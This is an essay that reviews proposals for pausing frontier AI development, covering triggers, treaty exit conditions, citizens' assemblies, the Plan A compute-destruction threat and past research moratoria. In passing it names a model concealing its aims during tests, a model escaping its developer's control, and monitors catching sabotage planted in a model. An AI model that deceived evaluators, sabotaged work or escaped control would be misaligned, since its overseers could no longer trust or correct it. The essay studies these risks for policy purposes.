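The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits should begin by the time AI fully automates coding. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Some think starting strict limits today would clearly be good, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good. An early start would mostly add time before coding is automated, rather than during the faster progress that follows. But if governments wait for the milestone, they may change their minds, or recognise it only after AI has passed more dangerous ones. The whole group supports a moderate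 trial now, so that officials and auditors can gain experience.

Others would build the capacity to regulate now and decide later whether to use it. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, better security for model parameters, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They expect these measures to cost taxpayers money but place little burden on companies. They oppose precautionary moratoria because strict rules could drive development to countries with less oversight, and because uncertainty about the risks makes it hard for legislators to know what to forbid.

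IFP takes a similar position in more detail. It recommends 23 preparatory measures, including at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre and guidelines that specify in advance what should happen if a model crosses a given threshold. It says it isn't arguing that the current automation of AI research justifies carrying out such a plan. It wants measures that would be cheap or useful even if the risks turned out to be small.

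Preparation is easy to defend because almost any later policy would need better information and trained staff. Whether it is enough depends on whether governments could still restrain AI after they finished preparing.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that they might not be able to. The paper, from MIRI, lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder. Barnett rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. They include:

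| Development | Effect on a later pause | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips spread to many owners, some through smuggling | Inspectors can't find enough of them | With difficulty |
| Companies learn to train models across scattered sites | Small, unmonitored groups of chips can work together | With difficulty |
| Training methods improve | Dangerous models need less compute | Almost impossible |
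| A company trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Inspectors have to monitor its use as well as training | Almost impossible |
| Businesses and the public come to depend on AI | Limits become more costly and less popular | With difficulty |
| Major powers refuse inspections | Rivals won't trust an agreement | Yes |

The fourth development matters most for timing. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training also leaves many copies on different machines. Even if a company deleted a dangerous model, it couldn't prove to a rival state that no copy remained.

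Better methods also put a deadline on a pause, though nobody knows when it is. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10^26 operations today. That requirement would fall to 10^22, the level below which the MIRI draft treaty requires no report, in 8.4 years at the slower rate or two and a quarter years at the faster one.

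Barnett expects no clear warning before the point of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, and nobody can reliably predict before training a model what it will do. Even so, the recommendations are mostly preparatory. Governments would put tamper-resistant location tracking on new chips, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, keep chip production concentrated, and start sharing information with China.

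So the practical disagreement with IFP and with Winter and Bullock is smaller than it first appears, because all of them want more information and stronger institutions now. But Barnett's argument also requires the limits to take effect before a company trains a model that makes them unenforceable. If a government spends three years preparing while companies automate AI research, it may have excellent inspectors too late for their inspections to be useful.

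The argument has two weaknesses. The ratings of reversibility are one researcher's judgements, and some obstacles could shrink with time, since verification technology may improve and a serious accident could make states more willing to accept inspections. Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model is also broad enough to include models that can substantially help to develop a directly harmful one. Barnett assumes that existing models don't meet this definition, but Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a strict reader could conclude that the window has begun to close. That uncertainty favours an early start but makes the definition hard to use as a legal threshold.

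### Choosing a trigger

A government that decides to wait before pausing needs to choose what will trigger the pause. The most direct trigger is a test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can break into a protected network or help somebody make a biological weapon. But testers need a finished or partly trained model, so a positive result comes too late to prevent that model, though it can stop the next one. If Barnett is right about deletion, the trigger has to be set well below the capability level that governments want to avoid.

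For runaway AI research, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* finds no single best trigger and suggests combining several: how much AI raises researchers' productivity, what share of a company's compute goes to internal research, and how fast scores on a capability index are rising. Measurements of these can conflict. In August 2026, according to IFP, Anthropic's own tests showed its Mythos models on a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration. By 30 November, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) was reporting METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. A law triggered by a doubling of the pace might therefore have applied or not, depending on whose measurements it used and whether they covered one company or the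 whole industry.

The trigger also has to allow for delay. Suppose the factor by which AI speeds up research doubles every four months, and officials need six months to confirm a measurement and bring limits into force. The factor grows 2.8-fold in that time, so for the limits to begin when it reaches 8, officials must act when they measure 2.8. If they wait until they measure 8, the factor will be about 23 by the time the limits begin.

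Unemployment data are more useful for controlling how quickly businesses adopt AI than for pausing its development. By the time job losses appear in national statistics, the models responsible are already in use, and a recession may have caused some of the losses. The essay recommends also looking for earlier evidence of which tasks AI is taking over and whether it is replacing workers or helping them. Such evidence could justify a tax on deployment, but it is of little use in judging whether the next model might escape its developer's control.

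### Automatic limits, schedules and judgement

Once a government has chosen a trigger, it can let the limits take effect automatically. This saves time and leaves companies no chance to lobby for an exception while the danger grows. But a faulty test can then stop everyone, and companies know exactly which score to stay under.

A schedule fixed in advance might tighten the cap every six months and then loosen it, unless somebody overrides the schedule. Companies can plan for it, and inspectors always know the current limit, but its designers have to forecast AI progress years ahead. Officials who decide case by case can use evidence that nobody anticipated, but they decide more slowly and face constant pressure from the companies.

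These methods work better together. A test result could trigger a 60-day halt, during which a regulator would review the evidence and decide whether to extend it. The legislature would still have to choose whether the halt lapses or continues if the regulator can't decide. If it lapses, a false alarm delays development by two months, but a deadlock would let development resume even when the danger is real. If it continues, a deadlock could keep a mistaken halt in place indefinitely.

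### Who decides

At present a few executives and officials make these choices, often in private. Austin argues whoever governs AI should be representative, transparent and accountable. IFP thinks only elected leaders have the legitimacy and power to shift resources across companies and agencies, and wants a technical body to advise them. But elected leaders in one country don't represent people elsewhere, and their rivals may not believe them.

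In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of companies and governments. They compare two linked races, one between companies and one between the United States and China, to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter goes after a hare only for fear that the others will. If the races work the same way, companies and states would need assurance that the others will cooperate more than they would need coercion. That assurance requires verification and a witness that every side believes, and evaluators hired by the companies can't be that witness.

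This account may be too hopeful about what each side wants. In Gan's game, a government gains more from an undetected advance than from mutual restraint, so it would cheat even if it fully trusted its rival. An assembly could not remove that temptation without inspectors who are likely to catch cheating. Where both sides prefer restraint, as in Carlsmith's example, a trusted witness could help a great deal.

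Speed is another difficulty. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an earlier essay by Landemore about what AI should be for, outlines a global consultation in three tiers. AI systems would gather people's views within months, participants would then deliberate online, and local and national assemblies would lead to a global one over several years. This process is far too slow for deciding whether to halt a training run next week, and its result would not be legally binding.

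*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes a sensible division of labour. An assembly would set the limits of emergency action beforehand, officials would make decisions during the emergency, and the assembly would review afterwards whether they had acted legitimately. For an AI pause, the assembly could decide which risks justify a halt, how long it may last without a vote, and what evidence officials must publish.

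Ordinary people have had such a role before, on a small scale. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA experiments and appointed a board of local residents to study them. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work proceed with a few safeguards beyond the federal ones, and the council agreed. The case shows that non-specialists can handle a technical dispute, though the board had months to work and didn't have to worry about a rival power.

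### Easing a pause in steps

Easing a pause too quickly would let AI capability jump by the full overhang, which is the gap between the level companies have reached and the level they could reach without the pause. Suppose a pause holds capability at 60 on an index for two years, while better chips and methods raise the reachable level by 10 points a year. If the pause then ends all at once, companies could go from 60 to 80 as fast as they can train the models.

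A cap that rose by 5 points every six months would prevent the jump, but the reachable level would rise just as fast, so the gap would stay at 20 points. Raising the cap by 5 points every three months would close the gap in two years, with capability rising at twice its original speed. If limits on chip production halved the growth of the reachable level, the slower schedule would close the gap in four years. Regulators therefore have to choose between a period of faster progress, continued limits on inputs, and a speed limit with no obvious end. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* notes that regulators could instead keep raising the cap slowly until technical limits make larger training runs impractical anyway.

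Regulators could require safety evidence before each step. For example, a company might have to show that its monitors catch planted sabotage by a model at 65 before anyone trains one at 70. Regulators could then learn from each level and stop again if a test fails. But if each company earns its own permission, the first to pass gains a lead, and the others will press the regulator to accept weaker evidence. If all companies must pass before any can proceed, one careless company can delay the rest.

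### Conditions for ending a pause

Finke distinguishes conditions that relax an agreement from those that end it, and examines eight comparable treaties or treaty systems on weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None defines a goal that would end the treaty once it was met. Their exit terms mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early.

Finke then rates seven designs on whether they would track the real risk (accuracy), whether everyone could tell that the condition had been met, how much freedom they leave states, and how well they have worked before:

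| Condition for relaxing limits | Accuracy | Ease of checking | States' freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
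| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A fixed end date is easy to check, but companies can prepare to race once the pause ends, and opponents of renewal know when to lobby. A treaty with no exit condition can still end if all its members agree. An absence of incidents is weak evidence that the pause can safely end, because AI that is safe under restrictions may not be safe without them. Somebody who wants the pause to continue could also cause an incident deliberately. If ending the pause requires a joint global project that includes a particular country, that country can prolong the pause by refusing to join.

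Progress in preparedness is the criterion closest to the purpose of a pause, but tests of it can mislead. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours. None of them got it to produce harmful output in all ten test cases, but several people did so within five days when its developers opened the challenge to the public. An expert council could weigh such results more flexibly than a fixed test could, though governments might reject its judgement if they cared more about unemployment, say, than about losing control of AI.

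Finke recommends a treaty that combines several designs. It would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments couldn't agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A state could also leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took to construct.

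The main risk in this design is the vote after five years. If extension needs everyone's consent, a government that wants to resume can reject every proposed condition and wait for the treaty to expire. Requiring a majority vote to end the treaty would prevent this, but fewer states would sign. The limit also has to be right. Finke assumes a fixed cap on training compute, but if methods became three times as efficient each year, a run at the cap by the time of the vote would match one that used 243 times as much compute when the treaty began.

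A pause could end in an unplanned collapse. Several arms treaties have collapsed or come close. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limited nuclear weapons, before the treaty expired.

### Plan A and the threat to destroy compute

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Executive summary* outlines this proposal, Plan A, in which the United States and China would declare their compute, pause all new training and later resume it under a regime that makes research public. Each could destroy the other's new compute, which is meant to discourage either side from breaking the deal.

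Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes an arrangement in which each government could respond to a breach by the other. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. Chinese data centres would be in Canada and depend on messages from the United States. If one government detected a breach, it would stop sending messages and destroy the other's data centres.

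The threat is necessary because compute keeps growing under the plan. Forethought calculates that compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. It cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

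A response that takes several days could therefore come too late. The cheating government might also copy its new model to a safe place before losing its data centres. Forethought worries most that the other government might not carry out the threat at all. Its rival would destroy its data centres in return, so the fear of retaliation that prevents attacks in nuclear deterrence would here keep it from punishing a breach. Both governments would also have to destroy chip factories and automated industry to prevent rapid rebuilding, and by then these could be most of the physical economy.

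Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the attack without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of two economies before anyone could intervene. Forethought's other suggestion is more attractive. It would limit chips and factories first and let capability rise slowly through better methods. Governments could add hardware later if that proved safer, but they would be very reluctant to destroy it once it was built. One drawback is that methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Another is that larger models whose reasoning people can read may be safer than smaller ones with more efficient but hidden reasoning.

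### How two research moratoria ended

Some opponents of a temporary AI pause expect it to become indefinite. They divide past moratoria into those that governments or scientists lifted quickly and those that became indefinite bans. Two cases usually placed in the first group show how a moratorium can end.

In July 1974 a committee of American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins or resistance to antibiotics. At the Asilomar conference in February 1975, scientists agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976 and began to relax them a few years later, as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated.

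The second halt concerned gain-of-function research, which gives a virus or other organism new abilities. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious. Some projects later received exemptions. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such experiments before funding them. The research remained disputed, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy.

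Neither case fits neatly into a choice between quick repeal and permanent prohibition. Rules replaced both halts, and the second lasted more than three years and later partly returned. Nuclear testing, a supposed example of the other group, is also more complicated. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States soon followed. The three governments did not sign a lasting ban until 1963, and it still allowed underground tests. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships, lasted about 14 years and ended after Japan gave notice of its withdrawal.

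However, the fear of a permanent AI pause doesn't depend on the two-way division. Germany's three-month moratorium on its older nuclear reactors in 2011 led to a complete phase-out, and Congress has renewed its supposedly temporary rule on embryo editing for a decade. An AI pause might be especially hard to lift, because a model could conceal its aims during tests and resuming would look more dangerous each year as the overhang grew. People worried about their jobs might also want to keep the pause after researchers had solved the original safety problem.

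A supporter can reply that extending a pause is right if the danger remains, and a failure only if the restrictions outlast the reasons for them. Having specific rules ready to replace the halt, as officials did in both research moratoria, may reduce that risk. Biologists could test weakened bacteria and learn which precautions worked, but AI researchers don't yet have an equally convincing way to show that a more capable model is safe. Work on a standard for showing this should therefore start before the pause does, with a named body responsible for it and a date by which governments must vote on the result.
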